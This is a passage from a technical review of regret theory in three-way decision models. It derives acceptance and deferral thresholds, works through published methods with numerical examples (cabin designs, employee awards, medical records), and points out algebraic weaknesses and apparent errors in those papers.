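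The two thresholds still move apart when measured in odds. The odds at α are 10 times the odds at β without regret and about 46 times at δ = 3. For any table, this ratio cannot fall if f is convex and f(0) = 0. Convexity makes f(a + c)/f(c) at least as large as (a + c)/c, and f(b + d)/f(b) at least as large as (b + d)/b. Subtracting 1 from both sides of each inequality and multiplying the results gives this result. Deferment disappears only when the ratio is below 1, so regret of this kind can never remove a deferment region.

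Regret can create a deferral region where there was none. An employer without regret never holds another interview that is worth only 0.4 in both states. At δ = 3, the employer holds one for every applicant with p between about 0.28 and 0.72. At p = 0.5, this means giving up a fifth of the expected payoff to avoid an even chance of a serious mistake. That is prudent if avoiding regret is a legitimate aim, as Bell suggested it could be, and a weakness if it is not.

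Proportional regret, like convex regret, can favour deferment if the evidence does not settle on a single probability. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, describes Ronald Yager's extension of minimax regret to such evidence. Suppose the evidence gives a weight of 0.75 to a good applicant and 0.15 to a poor one, and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. For the uncommitted weight, Yager's rule uses each action's largest regret across the two states. Hiring then has an expected maximal regret of 0.25 and another interview has 0.20, so the employer interviews. Had the 0.10 been split equally between the two states, p would have been 0.8 and the employer would have been indifferent. The review also shows that Yager's rule agrees with expected utility when no weight is uncommitted.

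### Could ordinary losses do the same?

A defender of the expected-loss view can accept every threshold above and still see no need for regret. With a loss of 2.718 for either mistake and 0.421 for another interview, Yao's formulas give thresholds of 0.155 and 0.845. Dividing both losses by 2.718 turns them into 1 and 0.155 and leaves the thresholds unchanged. An employer with δ = 1 therefore makes the same decisions as an employer without regret who puts the loss from another interview at 0.155 instead of 0.2. No number of decisions under this one loss table could distinguish them.

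The two accounts differ when the stakes change. If every payoff in the employer's table doubles, as it might for a more senior post, the losses double too and Yao's thresholds stay at 0.2 and 0.8. But for the employer with δ = 1, the shortfalls become 0.4 and 2, and α rises from about 0.845 to 0.894.

| Stakes, relative to the original table | α without regret | α at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.8 | 0.804 |
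| Half | 0.8 | 0.821 |
| Original | 0.8 | 0.845 |
| Double | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| Triple | 0.8 | 0.936 |

A user of the loss model could match the 0.894 by entering new losses for the senior post, and could do the same for the next post. The regret model uses one value of δ for every post, so a user can predict the thresholds at one level of stakes from observations at another, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

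This test requires doubling the stakes themselves, not just relabelling the payoffs. A value of δ estimated on one scale can give absurd results on another. For example, with the losses from Derner's robot system and δ = 1, the robot would execute an instruction only if the chance that it was unsafe was below about one in 180 million, compared with one in 19 without regret.

Doubling the stakes has another weakness as a test for regret if the payoffs are sums of money. Suppose an employer feels no regret but values an amount x at 1 − exp(−x), so that extra money matters less and less. This employer's α rises from about 0.871 on the original table to about 0.923 when the sums double, much as it would with regret. The test works only if the payoffs are utilities, or if the researcher has measured how the person values money.

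Under regret theory, removing an action can change the choice between the actions that remain. Suppose this week's hiring budget is spent, so the employer can only hold another interview or turn the applicant away, and the payoffs of both are unchanged. Under expected utility, β depends only on those two actions, so it stays the same however the employer values money. Under regret theory, β changes because the best available payoff for a good applicant falls from 1 to 0.8. Turning away a good applicant now has a shortfall of 0.8, and interviewing one has none. At δ = 3, β rises from about 0.051 to 0.086. An applicant with p = 0.07 therefore gets another interview when the employer can hire and a rejection when it cannot, even though the employer would not hire this applicant in either case.

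Decision theorists call such a reversal a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Ida, a player who minimises regret, is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three is withdrawn, she strictly prefers one of the other two. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* uses axioms that let the preference between two acts depend on the other acts available. Quiggin's assumption prevents only dominated options from affecting the choice, and hiring is not dominated. Within a fixed list, however, each action still has a single expected value of f, so a best action always exists. Comparing actions in pairs does not guarantee this.

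Prospect theory, the other main psychological theory in this literature, also values outcomes by comparison, but with a fixed reference point such as the status quo. Outcomes above it count as gains and outcomes below it as losses, and losses weigh more than equal gains. *An Interval-Valued Three-Way Decision Model Based on Cumulative Prospect Theory*, for example, measures the distance between two uncertain outcomes differently for gains and for losses. If the employer's reference point is 0.5 and losses count double, α is about 0.867, leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities. Adding 0.5 to all six payoffs puts every outcome at or above the reference point, so α falls back to 0.8. Under regret theory with δ = 1, α is 0.845 in both cases because the shortfalls have not changed. Withdrawing the option to hire, however, changes β under regret theory but not under prospect theory.

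### How published models attach regret to losses

In *Risk interval-valued three-way decisions model with regret theory*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied regret to the loss function of Yao's model, with each loss given as an interval instead of a single number. Their abstract describes a psychological comparison between the current choice and "other choices", without limiting these to the best one. They studied the effect of regret in a simulation and used the model to allocate resources to projects, with online films as the example.

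In *A Regret-Based Three-Way Decision Model Under Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Environment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) start from an outcome matrix, a table like the employer's that lists the result of each action in each state. The "fuzzy environment" covers judgements so vague that even the degree to which something counts as "good" is known only within a range. In *A regret-theory-based three-way decision method*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) object that the outcome matrix is "subjectively given".

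The same objection applies to Yao's losses, but exponential regret makes it more serious. If the employer overstates the shortfall from a bad hire by 10%, the odds required for hiring rise by 12.5% if regret is ignored and by 37% at δ = 3.

*A Novel Group Three-Way Decision Method Integrating Regret Theory and Consensus Reaching* (Pan, He and Wang, 2024) also uses interval losses, here from a group of experts. According to the abstract, the method transforms the loss functions into regret-based interval losses and classifies each case by applying rules directly to the intervals. It then helps experts whose classifications are far from the group's revise their opinions.

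When each action is compared with the best action, an interval can be transformed by applying f to both ends, because f always increases. If the employer knows only that another interview is worth between 0.7 and 0.9, the interview's shortfall is between 0.1 and 0.3. At δ = 3, the regret-adjusted shortfall is between 0.45 and 1.76. The acceptance threshold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 without regret, but only from about 0.91 to 0.98 with it. An applicant with p = 0.85 is therefore a borderline case without regret, but clearly should get another interview at δ = 3.

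These calculations follow Quiggin's rule, and the thresholds should not be attributed to any of the three models, whose regret terms may make other comparisons. *Sequential three-way group decision-making for double hierarchy hesitant fuzzy linguistic term set* (2024) does cite Quiggin, and describes regret as rising with the result of the best alternative. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Three-way decision with regret theory and T-spherical fuzzy interactional Aczél-Alsina aggregation operators*, use a formula with the same structure as V above, a utility plus 1 − exp(−δΔv), where Δv is the difference from the best. But their "best" is the highest-rated alternative, so an employer using the formula would compare each applicant with the strongest applicant in the pool.

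## Regret between alternatives: losses built from comparisons among cases

An employer with one vacancy may hire a capable applicant and still regret it, because a better one went to another firm. Hiring was the right action for that applicant, so the regret comes from comparing one applicant with another. Many recent applied models use such comparisons. They score every alternative, adjust the scores for regret, and turn the differences between scores into losses from accepting, deferring and rejecting.

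The comparison makes most sense when alternatives compete for the same place, like patients waiting for one free bed. A loan officer who can approve every sound application doesn't have to turn down one applicant to approve another, so has little reason to feel this kind of regret.

### Losses computed from scores

These models address the complaint that somebody has to supply Yao's six losses. *Sequential three-way group decision-making for double hierarchy hesitant fuzzy linguistic term set* criticizes Yao's values for coming from individual experience and staying fixed, while real losses vary. Sun and colleagues add that early studies usually gave every alternative the same losses, ignoring the differences between them. In *A novel three-way decision model under multiple-criteria environment*, Jia and Liu proposed a way to calculate losses when there are several criteria. Chen and Zou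 explain that this method derives the losses from evaluations the decision maker has already collected, so nobody has to set them by hand.

As before, the correct action in each state has a relative loss of zero. Let c be an alternative's score, and let max and min be the best and worst scores in the pool.

| Action | Good (X) | Not good (not-X) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | max − c |
| Defer | θ(c − min) | θ(max − c) |
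| Reject | c − min | 0 |

Wrongly rejecting an alternative costs its lead over the worst one, and wrongly accepting it costs its distance from the best. Deferring costs the fraction θ of whichever loss applies. Yao's formulas then give

α = (1 − θ)(max − c) / [(1 − θ)(max − c) + θ(c − min)]

β = θ(max − c) / [θ(max − c) + (1 − θ)(c − min)]

Suppose three applicants score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and θ is 0.2. For the middle applicant, the loss is 0.2 for wrong acceptance and 0.3 for wrong rejection. The loss for deferring is 0.06 if the applicant is good and 0.04 if not. So α is 0.16/0.22, or about 0.73, and β is 0.04/0.28, or about 0.14. With several attributes, the model calculates the losses for each attribute and takes their weighted average.

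Every alternative now has its own pair of thresholds, and those of the top and bottom applicants are extreme. The top applicant has max − c = 0, so accepting brings no loss in either state, and the employer should hire this applicant even if p is 0.05. The bottom applicant has c − min = 0, so rejecting never brings a loss, even at p = 0.95. The losses measure an applicant's standing in the pool, not whether the pool as a whole is good or bad. Because they depend on the pool, a new applicant can change everyone else's thresholds.

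Relative losses do not include regret, and they assume complete rationality and a linear relation between evaluation and loss. *Sequential three-way group decision-making* treats these assumptions as too simple for people who feel regret and rejoicing, so it adds regret to a calculation that starts from gains. Accepting a good alternative earns its full evaluation, rejecting one that is not good earns the complement of its evaluation, and deferring earns a fraction of either amount. Both ends of this scale are fixed, so the gains do not depend on the pool of alternatives, but regret does because it is measured against the best alternative in the pool.

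Other papers apply the same approach to other kinds of data. *A three-way multi-attribute decision making method based on regret theory* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) calculates regret-based utilities from heart disease records. *Regret-based three-way decision making with possibility dominance and SPA theory* (Mondal, Roy and Pamučar, 2023) derives relative utilities from regret theory for tables with missing entries.

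### Eight cabin designs

Sun and colleagues give a worked example with figures at every stage. Experts from a shipyard in Weihai, China, rated eight cabin designs for a medium-sized cruise ship on aesthetics, technology, environment, human-machine fit and economy. Each rating is a T-spherical fuzzy number, which consists of three degrees between 0 and 1: how far the design satisfies the attribute, how far the expert is neutral, and how far the design fails it. The t-th powers of the three degrees must add up to at most 1, and in this example t is 1.

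The calculation runs as follows, with the environment ratings of designs 3 and 7 as illustration.

1. The score is half of (1 + satisfaction − failure). Design 3, with degrees of 0.200 and 0.359, scores 0.42. Design 7, with 0.504 and 0.148, scores 0.68, the best of the eight.
2. A slightly concave function turns the scores into utilities of 0.403 and 0.634. Regret compares each design with the best one on that attribute. With δ = 0.6, design 3 has R(−0.231) = −0.148 and design 7 has no regret.
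3. The relative utility is c = [κu + (1 − κ)R]/u, where κ sets the balance between utility and regret. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) With κ = 0.5, design 3 gets 0.316 and design 7 gets 0.5.
4. These values go into Jia and Liu's table with θ = 0.2. The weights come from how much the scores vary, and environment gets the largest, 0.39. Over all five attributes, wrongly accepting design 3 costs 0.102 and wrongly rejecting it costs 0.039. For design 7 the two losses are 0.012 and 0.129.
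5. Yao's formulas turn each design's losses into its own α and β.
6. For the probabilities, Sun and colleagues construct an ideal design from the best ratings and an anti-ideal from the worst. A design's p is its distance from the anti-ideal divided by the sum of its two distances. This measure comes from TOPSIS, a common ranking method.

| Design | p | β | α | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.70 | Defer |
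| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.62 | Defer |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.91 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | Defer |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.61 | Defer |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.68 | Defer |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.27 | Accept |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.81 | Defer |

The decisions here depend mostly on the thresholds. Designs 6 and 7 have almost the same probability of being good, but the yard accepts one at 0.63 and would need 0.68 to accept the other. An alternative halfway between best and worst would have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 at this θ. If all eight designs had those thresholds, the yard would defer all of them.

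Sun and colleagues also rank the designs, first by region and then by expected loss within each region. Their written rule puts larger losses first among accepted and deferred designs, but their published ranking (7, 2, 1, 5, 4, 8, 6, 3) puts smaller losses first. Among the deferred designs, design 2 comes first, with a loss of 0.0123, and design 6 comes last, with 0.0150. Their other results follow the same order, so the mistake is probably in the wording of the rule.

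Reversing the order would not make it a good ranking, though. Design 6, the deferred design closest to acceptance, comes last because it is probably good, so deferring it has a high expected loss. The ranking uses the expected loss of the best available action, which can be high for a strong design or a weak one.

### A ratio that regret cannot change

The two threshold formulas are simpler in odds. Write r for (max − c)/(c − min), the loss from wrong acceptance divided by the loss from wrong rejection. With several attributes, r is the ratio of the two weighted averages. Then

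α/(1 − α) = r(1 − θ)/θ

β/(1 − β) = rθ/(1 − θ)

Dividing the odds at α by the odds at β cancels the ratio r and gives ((1 − θ)/θ)². Regret affects the thresholds only through r, so this quotient is the same whatever the regret function, its parameters or the scores.

At θ = 0.2, the odds at α should be 16 times the odds at β, and Sun's figures agree. The odds at α and β are 0.374 and 0.0233 for design 7, and 10.5 and 0.659 for design 3. The ratio is about 16 in both cases, although α is 0.27 for design 7 and 0.91 for design 3.

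Regret can therefore raise or lower both thresholds together, but it cannot change the ratio of their odds. In terms of probability, the range between the thresholds is widest at r = 1, where it runs from θ to 1 − θ, and it narrows as it moves towards 0 or 1.

Regret between actions has a different effect. The ratio in the employer's original table is also 16 without regret, but it rises to about 348 at δ = 3 because the small shortfall from another interview adds little regret. In the models based on alternatives, regret enters the scores first and the loss from deferring is then a fixed fraction of the loss from a mistake, so regret increases both losses in the same proportion.

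Jia and Liu allow a separate θ for each attribute. The ratio then lies between the values of ((1 − θ)/θ)² for the largest and smallest θ, and regret can change it only within those limits.

Deferment disappears at θ = 0.5 because the ratio in the formula falls to 1 there, so α and β are equal. The ratio is 16 at θ = 0.2 and 2.25 at θ = 0.4. With the cabin losses, six designs are deferred at θ = 0.2, four at 0.4 and none at 0.5. Sun and colleagues also found only acceptances and rejections at θ = 0.5 and above.

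When θ is above 0.5, Sun and colleagues' procedure can accept designs that have a smaller expected loss if rejected. In this range α is below β, so only γ, the threshold between accepting and rejecting, should count. With one attribute, γ is (max − c)/(max − min), which does not contain θ, so raising θ further should change nothing. But the published rule first checks whether p is at least α, and α keeps falling as θ rises. At θ = 0.6, the rule wrongly accepts designs 1, 4 and 8. Design 4, for example, has an expected loss of 0.038 if accepted and 0.033 if rejected. Sun and colleagues report that a larger θ moves designs from rejection to acceptance, and they describe this as relaxing the acceptance criterion. They recommend values from 0.5 to 0.8 for urgent decisions, so the error affects most of the range they recommend.

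### Why the regret parameters hardly matter

Sun and colleagues varied δ and κ from 0.1 to 0.8 and found almost no change in the ranking. Design 7 always came first and design 3 last. They take this as a sign that the method is robust.

The δ = 0.6 row in their results is most likely an error. It gives the order 7, 5, 6, 2, 8, 4, 1, 3, but the main example also uses δ = 0.6, and its expected losses produce the main ranking. The rows for 0.5 and 0.7 repeat the main ranking too, and because the losses change smoothly with δ, the order is unlikely to change at 0.6 and change back by 0.7. Without that row, the ranking does not depend on δ in the range they tested.

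The stability under changes in κ follows from the algebra. Apart from the tiny constant, the relative utility equals κ + (1 − κ)R/u. The first term is the same for every design, so it drops out of max − c and c − min. The factor 1 − κ multiplies every loss equally, so it cancels from the thresholds. Someone who puts 10% of the weight on regret therefore gets the same decisions and ranking as someone who puts 90% on it, so varying κ cannot show whether the method is robust.

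δ has little effect here because the differences in utility are small. The largest gap between two designs on any attribute is about 0.23. At δ = 0.6, the exponential function gives a regret of 0.148 for that gap, and a straight line would give 0.138. Regret is therefore almost proportional to the gap, and the curvature that δ adds changes the result little. If we repeat the calculation with other values of δ, design 7's α is about 0.28 when δ is close to zero, 0.27 at 0.6 and 0.23 at 3.

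If δ is exactly zero, every design has the same relative utility, all the losses vanish and the thresholds are undefined, so this setting does not give a version of the method without regret. The paper's nearest test of regret replaces the relative utility with an older perceived utility, the sum of utility and regret. This changes the order of designs 1 and 5 and produces a near-tie between 4 and 8. But both versions include regret, so comparing them cannot show what regret contributes.

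### Rejoicing over the worst alternative

Qian, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Sequential Three-Way Multi-Attribute Decision-Making Method Based on Regret Theory*, compare each alternative with both ends of the pool. On each attribute, an alternative with utility u gets the score

D = R(u − min) + R(u − max)

The first term is the rejoicing at doing better than the worst alternative, and the second is the regret at doing worse than the best. After rescaling, D replaces c in Jia and Liu's table. Qian and colleagues prove that α exceeds β whenever θ is below 0.5, and that α falls and β rises as θ grows.

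Their example concerns sixteen employees, four of whom won an employee-of-the-year award. The data cover education, performance and job title, each recorded at three levels of detail. Education, for instance, is either high or low at the coarsest level, while the finest level distinguishes graduates, undergraduates, high school students and others. The procedure begins with education and performance at the coarsest level, accepts or rejects the employees it can, and defers the rest. It reconsiders the deferred employees at the next level of detail, and after the finest level it adds job title and starts again.

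With θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.6, the procedure accepted the four award winners, rejected the other twelve employees and deferred no one. Jia and Liu's method, which does not include regret, gave the same result. The sequence of steps mattered much more than regret. When Qian and colleagues removed the sequence, their method accepted ten employees, six of whom had not won the award.

The perfect match is also less impressive than it looks, because the procedure uses the award results. An employee's p is the share of award winners among that employee and everyone who does at least as well. A non-winner just below the four winners is grouped with them and so gets a p of 0.8. At each finer level, the procedure recalculates p among the remaining employees only. Once it has accepted all the winners, p is zero for everyone left, and it rejects them whatever the thresholds are.

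Qian and colleagues also tested larger public data sets, including one of 1,728 cars. On the car data, their method made fewer errors than Jia and Liu's, which rejected every car. The advantage could again come from the sequence of steps, because they never tested the same sequence with losses that leave out regret.

In a small example, regret aversion lowers the acceptance threshold α in their formula. Three alternatives score 0, 0.5 and 1 on a single attribute, utility equals the score, and θ = 0.1. If regret is proportional, the middle alternative is equally far from the other two, and its α is 0.90. At δ = 3, D is −19.09 for the worst alternative, −2.70 for the middle one and 0.95 for the best. This puts the middle alternative 3.66 below the best and 16.38 above the worst. The loss from wrongly accepting it is therefore much smaller than the loss from wrongly rejecting it, so its α falls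 to about 0.67.

| Regret rule for the middle alternative | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Between alternatives, δ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Between alternatives, δ = 3 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Between actions, δ = 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The last row applies the regret-adjusted shortfall f to the losses of the first row, which are 0.5 for a mistake and 0.05 for deferring. This moves α in the opposite direction from regret between actions. Regret aversion makes people demand more evidence before accepting this alternative when they compare actions, but less when they compare alternatives, because most of the regret then falls on the worst alternative and those in the middle look good by comparison. A researcher who fits one model to a person's choices could therefore infer strong regret aversion from choices that would be evidence against it under the other model.

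Rejoicing has nothing to do with the fall in α. For any fixed comparison point m,

R(x − m) = 1 − exp(δm) exp(−δx)

Changing m only multiplies exp(−δx) by a different constant. Adding a second comparison point also changes this multiplier and adds a constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With one attribute, the thresholds are therefore identical whether the model uses regret against the best, rejoicing over the worst, or both. With several attributes, the choice can change the thresholds because it changes how heavily each attribute counts.

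The same algebra makes it hard to attribute the effect to regret. With a single attribute, an employer who never compares applicants but values a score of x at 1 − exp(−δx) has exactly the thresholds that the table gives for regret between alternatives. Decisions on this pool therefore cannot distinguish a regret-averse employer from one who cares more about avoiding the worst applicants than about hiring excellent ones.

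It also explains why rankings barely respond to δ here. D always increases with the score, so δ cannot change the order on a single attribute, and on several attributes it affects only the trade-offs between them. When Qian and colleagues raised δ from 0.2 to 50.2 in survival data on 306 patients, the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.996. The regions were less stable. As δ grew, more cases were accepted, more were rejected and fewer were deferred.

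### One set of evaluations for both p and the thresholds

Yao's model keeps the probability separate from the losses, but Sun and colleagues calculate both from the same ratings. A design's high ratings therefore count in its favour twice. They give it a high probability p, because it is close to the ideal, and a low acceptance threshold α, because it is close to the best design.

The effect is easy to work out for a single attribute. Let s be an alternative's position between the worst score, at 0, and the best, at 1. Its closeness to the ideal is also s, so p = s, while r = (1 − s)/s. The employer accepts when

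s/(1 − s) ≥ [(1 − θ)/θ] (1 − s)/s

which means that the square of s/(1 − s) must be at least (1 − θ)/θ. At θ = 0.2 the employer accepts when s is at least 2/3, and by the same steps rejects when s is at most 1/3. With the same losses for every applicant, the cuts would be at 0.8 and 0.2. Counting the score twice therefore shrinks the deferment range from 0.6 to 0.33, with no new information about anyone. The calculation of probabilities, losses and individual thresholds has also turned into two fixed cuts on the original score.

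With five attributes, the two uses can give conflicting rankings. Cabin design 2 is third best of the eight by its losses but seventh by its probability. Both figures summarise the same ratings, and the model includes no justification for using one to measure evidence and the other to measure what is at stake.

It is also unclear what p is the probability of. A test can show whether a patient has an infection, but no later event reveals whether a cabin design was "good" if good means close to an ideal made from the ratings. Chen and Zou's method compares each alternative with the group that does at least as well, itself included. An alternative is outstanding if its group is small, and its p is the share of outstanding alternatives in that group. Suppose, in their example with five investment funds, that a group is small if it has at most two members. Funds 3 and 4 are then outstanding and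 fund 2 is not. Fund 2's group consists of funds 2, 3, 4 and 5, two of which are outstanding, so its probability of being outstanding is 0.5 even though the definition has already ruled it out.

It is also doubtful that the regret term measures regret in Bell's sense. Bell's decision maker feels regret after learning how an uncertain choice turned out. The shipyard knows before it decides that design 3 has lower ratings than design 7, and the calculation uses nothing it learns later. The regret term therefore measures a known difference in quality and would be the same if there were no uncertainty.

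Models without regret can also derive both losses and probabilities from the same evaluations. *Three-way decisions in generalized intuitionistic fuzzy environments*, a survey, describes an investment model by Jiang and Hu that derives costs and revenues from the evaluations of each alternative, then applies TOPSIS to the same evaluations to obtain the probability. The survey criticises the model's hand-set weights but not its use of the same evaluations for both purposes. Qian and colleagues present the inclusion of regret in both losses and probabilities as an advantage of their model, since earlier models had included it in only one of the two.

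*Sequential three-way group decision-making* gives the best reply. Methods that estimate p from past cases need to know how those cases turned out, and tables of expert evaluations usually lack such labels. Asking the decision maker for a probability instead can lead to large errors. The paper argues that comparisons between alternatives are a workable source in these circumstances. It describes the difficulty fairly, since a shipyard choosing among new designs, for example, has no record of how they performed. But closeness to an ideal is still not a probability when labels are missing, so the error tolerances that Yao's thresholds provide no longer hold. An α of 0.27 does not mean that the yard tolerates mistakes in up to 73% of such acceptances.

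A second defence is that quality may affect both the probability and the losses. An excellent applicant may be more likely to succeed and also more costly to lose. That is plausible, but the employer then needs evidence for each effect, such as the results of earlier hires for p and the value of the work for the losses. In the robot system, Derner fits the probability estimate without reference to the losses, so an operator who changes the losses can recompute every decision from the stored probabilities. In the cabin model, a changed rating alters p, α and β together, so nobody can tell from the decision whether the yard has revised its beliefs or its priorities. If the result is just two cut-offs on a score anyway, the six losses may be unnecessary, and some models do without them.

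## Regret as a ranking score: regions cut without payoffs for actions

A hospital with more patients than it can treat at once must decide whom to treat first, whom to keep under observation and whom to send home. A ranking split into top, middle and bottom seems to be enough for that. This view fits Yao's looser definition of a three-way decision, and it requires neither losses for the three actions nor a probability that a case is good. The model gives every alternative a score that includes regret, then cuts the ranking at two points.

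Wang and colleagues, who objected in 2023 to subjective outcome matrices, built a method of this kind for tables with missing entries. They point out that earlier methods for such tables need either losses from the decision maker or a column with an overall verdict on each case, and real databases seldom have that column. Their main example is medical records, where test results can go missing when hospitals store or transfer data, but doctors still have to sort the patients.

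### From incomplete ratings to one score

The method first compares alternatives in pairs on each attribute, even if a rating is missing. In one illustration, a company rates ten job candidates on four attributes. For professional knowledge, three candidates have a 2, two have a 3, two have a 4 and three have no rating. The method uses the shares 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 as the probabilities that a missing rating is a 2, a 3 or a 4. If a tie counts as worse, an unrated candidate is worse than one with a 3 with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Such probabilities are too low, because the total includes the unrated candidates and the three shares add up to only 0.7. When both ratings are known, the method uses their relative gap instead, which is 0.5 for a 2 against a 4.

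These comparisons determine the attribute weights, with more weight going to attributes that separate the candidates more. In this example, work attitude gets 0.32 and business ability gets 0.14, though many employers would want the reverse. The weights are objective in the sense that nobody chose them, but an attribute that varies more doesn't necessarily matter more.

The rest of the calculation reduces each alternative to one number:

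1. Divide each rating by the highest known rating on that attribute, and take the weighted average.
2. Divide this average by the highest average in the pool. The result is the satisfaction score Q, which is 1 for the best alternative.
3. Compare the alternative with every other one. Each comparison gives a difference in utility plus the regret or rejoicing R(Q − Q′), where Q′ is the other alternative's score.
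4. Add up the results of all the comparisons.
5. Rescale the totals so that the worst alternative has 0 and the best has 1.
6. Accept the alternatives within a chosen width of 1, reject those within the same width of 0, and defer the rest.

The first step uses a rating on every attribute, and its formula doesn't cover missing ratings. Wang and colleagues remark that an unknown rating generally takes one of the more frequent values, so they may have filled in the missing ratings with such values.

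The treatment of missing data does not depend on regret. In *A prospect theory-driven three-way decision framework*, Zhang and Yu (2025) use the same comparisons but replace regret theory with prospect theory.

With the width of 0.36 used in the main tests, the method accepts alternatives that score above 0.64 and rejects those that score below 0.36. Yao's formulas give the same two cuts if either mistake has a loss of 1, deferring has a loss of 0.36, and the score is a probability. But the best alternative always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, so the score is not a probability. The method therefore accepts at least one patient for treatment and rejects at least one, even if all are healthy or all are ill.

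Wang and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.36. The choice of width still involves the judgement that Yao's losses would have expressed, but hides it, which makes it harder to discuss. The location of the cuts is also somewhat uncertain. They report that a larger width put more patients in the deferment region in their sensitivity test, but under the published rule it can only put fewer there, so either the rule or the description of the test must be wrong.

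### The order comes from the satisfaction score alone

The first test used echocardiogram data on 73 patients, with five attributes and at most two missing values per patient. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9557 (1 means identical orders) with the ranking from an earlier method that does not include regret. The second test used complete data on 97 cases from a breast cancer study, with seven attributes. The ranking's correlations with those from six other methods were all above 0.96. When Wang and colleagues deleted entries from this table at random, the new rankings had an average correlation with the original of 0.98 with 5% of entries missing and 0.96 with 20% missing.

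They present these figures as evidence that the method is valid and stable, but the figures cannot support the use of regret because regret does not affect the ranking.

To see why, take the utility function in its standard form,

u(Q) = (1 − exp(−ρQ))/ρ

where ρ is a positive number, the person's risk aversion. For a pool of n alternatives, the total for an alternative with satisfaction score Q is

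F = n u(Q) − K exp(−δQ) + constant

Here K is the sum of exp(δQ′) over the whole pool, and both K and the constant are the same for every alternative. The first term rises with Q. In the second, exp(−δQ) falls as Q rises, so subtracting it makes F rise too. An alternative with a higher Q therefore has a higher total whatever the value of δ, so regret can change the distances between alternatives but not their order.

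The ranking follows the order of the weighted averages from the first step. One of the six methods in the breast cancer comparison is also a weighted average, so the close agreement is expected. The tests with deleted entries show how robust the weights and averages are to missing data, and neither of these uses regret.

This argument depends on a minus sign that is missing from the printed method, where the utility formula has exp(ρQ) instead of exp(−ρQ). As printed, the formula makes utility fall as satisfaction rises. With ρ and δ both set to 0.3, as in the main tests, that fall would outweigh the regret term and reverse the whole ranking. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's background section has the minus sign and a reversed ranking would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.9557 with an earlier one. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the 2023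 method, also print the standard form in *Behavioral three-way decision based multi-attribute decision-making*.

### What regret does to the spacing

The cuts are at fixed distances from the two ends, so a change in spacing can still move an alternative from one region to another. Suppose three applicants have Q = 0, 0.5 and 1, and utility equals Q. The table shows their totals and the middle applicant's rescaled score.

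| δ | Total, worst | Total, middle | Total, best | Middle, rescaled | Decision at width 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 1 | −3.87 | −0.26 | 2.53 | 0.56 | Defer |
| 2 | −9.61 | −1.09 | 3.00 | 0.68 | Accept |
| 3 | −24.07 | −2.70 | 3.23 | 0.78 | Accept |

The middle applicant moves from deferment to acceptance at a δ of about 1.7, even though the information about all three applicants is unchanged. As in the models that build losses from alternatives, the worst applicant receives most of the regret, so the middle one is close to the top by comparison.

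With this utility, regret aversion raises every score between the two ends, so it can only add acceptances and remove rejections. Regret between actions, by contrast, widened the employer's deferment range.

The middle applicant's score also depends on the rest of the pool, and it is higher when the competition is stronger, which an employer with one vacancy would find hard to defend. Let δ be 2, and add nineteen more applicants with Q = 0, so that twenty are at the bottom. The middle applicant then scores 0.63 and the employer defers. If the nineteen have Q = 1 instead, the score is 0.70 and the employer accepts. This happens because strong competitors increase K, which gives regret more weight relative to utility, and regret raises scores in the middle of the scale.

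With the curved utility function, regret can disappear from the decision altogether. If δ and ρ are equal, the total becomes

F = constant − (n/ρ + K) exp(−ρQ)

Rescaling removes both the constant and the factor in brackets. The result depends on ρ and the satisfaction scores, and is exactly what the method would give with utility alone. Wang and colleagues set δ and ρ to 0.3 in both main tests, so with the minus sign restored, deleting regret and rejoicing from the calculation would have left every patient in the same region. At these values, the middle applicant in the example scores 0.54 with or without regret.

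Regret raises the middle scores if δ is greater than ρ and lowers them if δ is smaller. In a sensitivity test on the heart patients, the number of acceptances grew as δ and ρ increased together. That result does not isolate the effect of regret, because a higher ρ increases acceptances even without regret. A useful test would fix ρ and compare the regions at several values of δ, including zero.

Pang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-granularity Intuitionistic Fuzzy Three-Way Decision Model Based on Regret Theory*, give regret an even smaller role. In their example, three experts assess nine employees of a logistics company. To accept an employee, the optimistic strategy requires support from at least one expert's ratings, and the pessimistic strategy requires it from all three. Both accept employees 2 and 3, but the pessimistic strategy rejects employees 4 and 9, whom the optimistic one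 defers. The model uses regret only afterwards, to rank the employees within each region. The regret terms are at most 0.07, compared with utilities of roughly 3 to 8, and they have the wrong sign, so an employee gets a small bonus for falling short of the ideal.

### An error rate with no charge for deferral

If agreement between rankings cannot show that regret helps, the accuracy of the regions might. Wang and colleagues measure it by the misclassification rate:

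(good cases rejected + cases not good accepted) / all cases

Deferred cases count in the denominator of the error rate but never count as errors. A method that defers every case therefore has an error rate of zero, and the published rule defers every case when the width is zero.

On the heart data, the method had a lower error rate than all but one of its rivals. That rival made no errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its hand-set losses. On a set of hepatitis data, their method had the lowest error rate. But of the four methods compared, only theirs and one other produced a deferment region, so the remaining two had to decide every case, including the hard ones.

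Suppose a hospital must either treat or send home each of 100 patients and makes 20 mistakes. If it instead deferred 40 patients chosen at random, it would make about 12 mistakes among the other 60. Its misclassification rate across all 100 patients would fall from 20% to about 12% without any improvement in its judgement.

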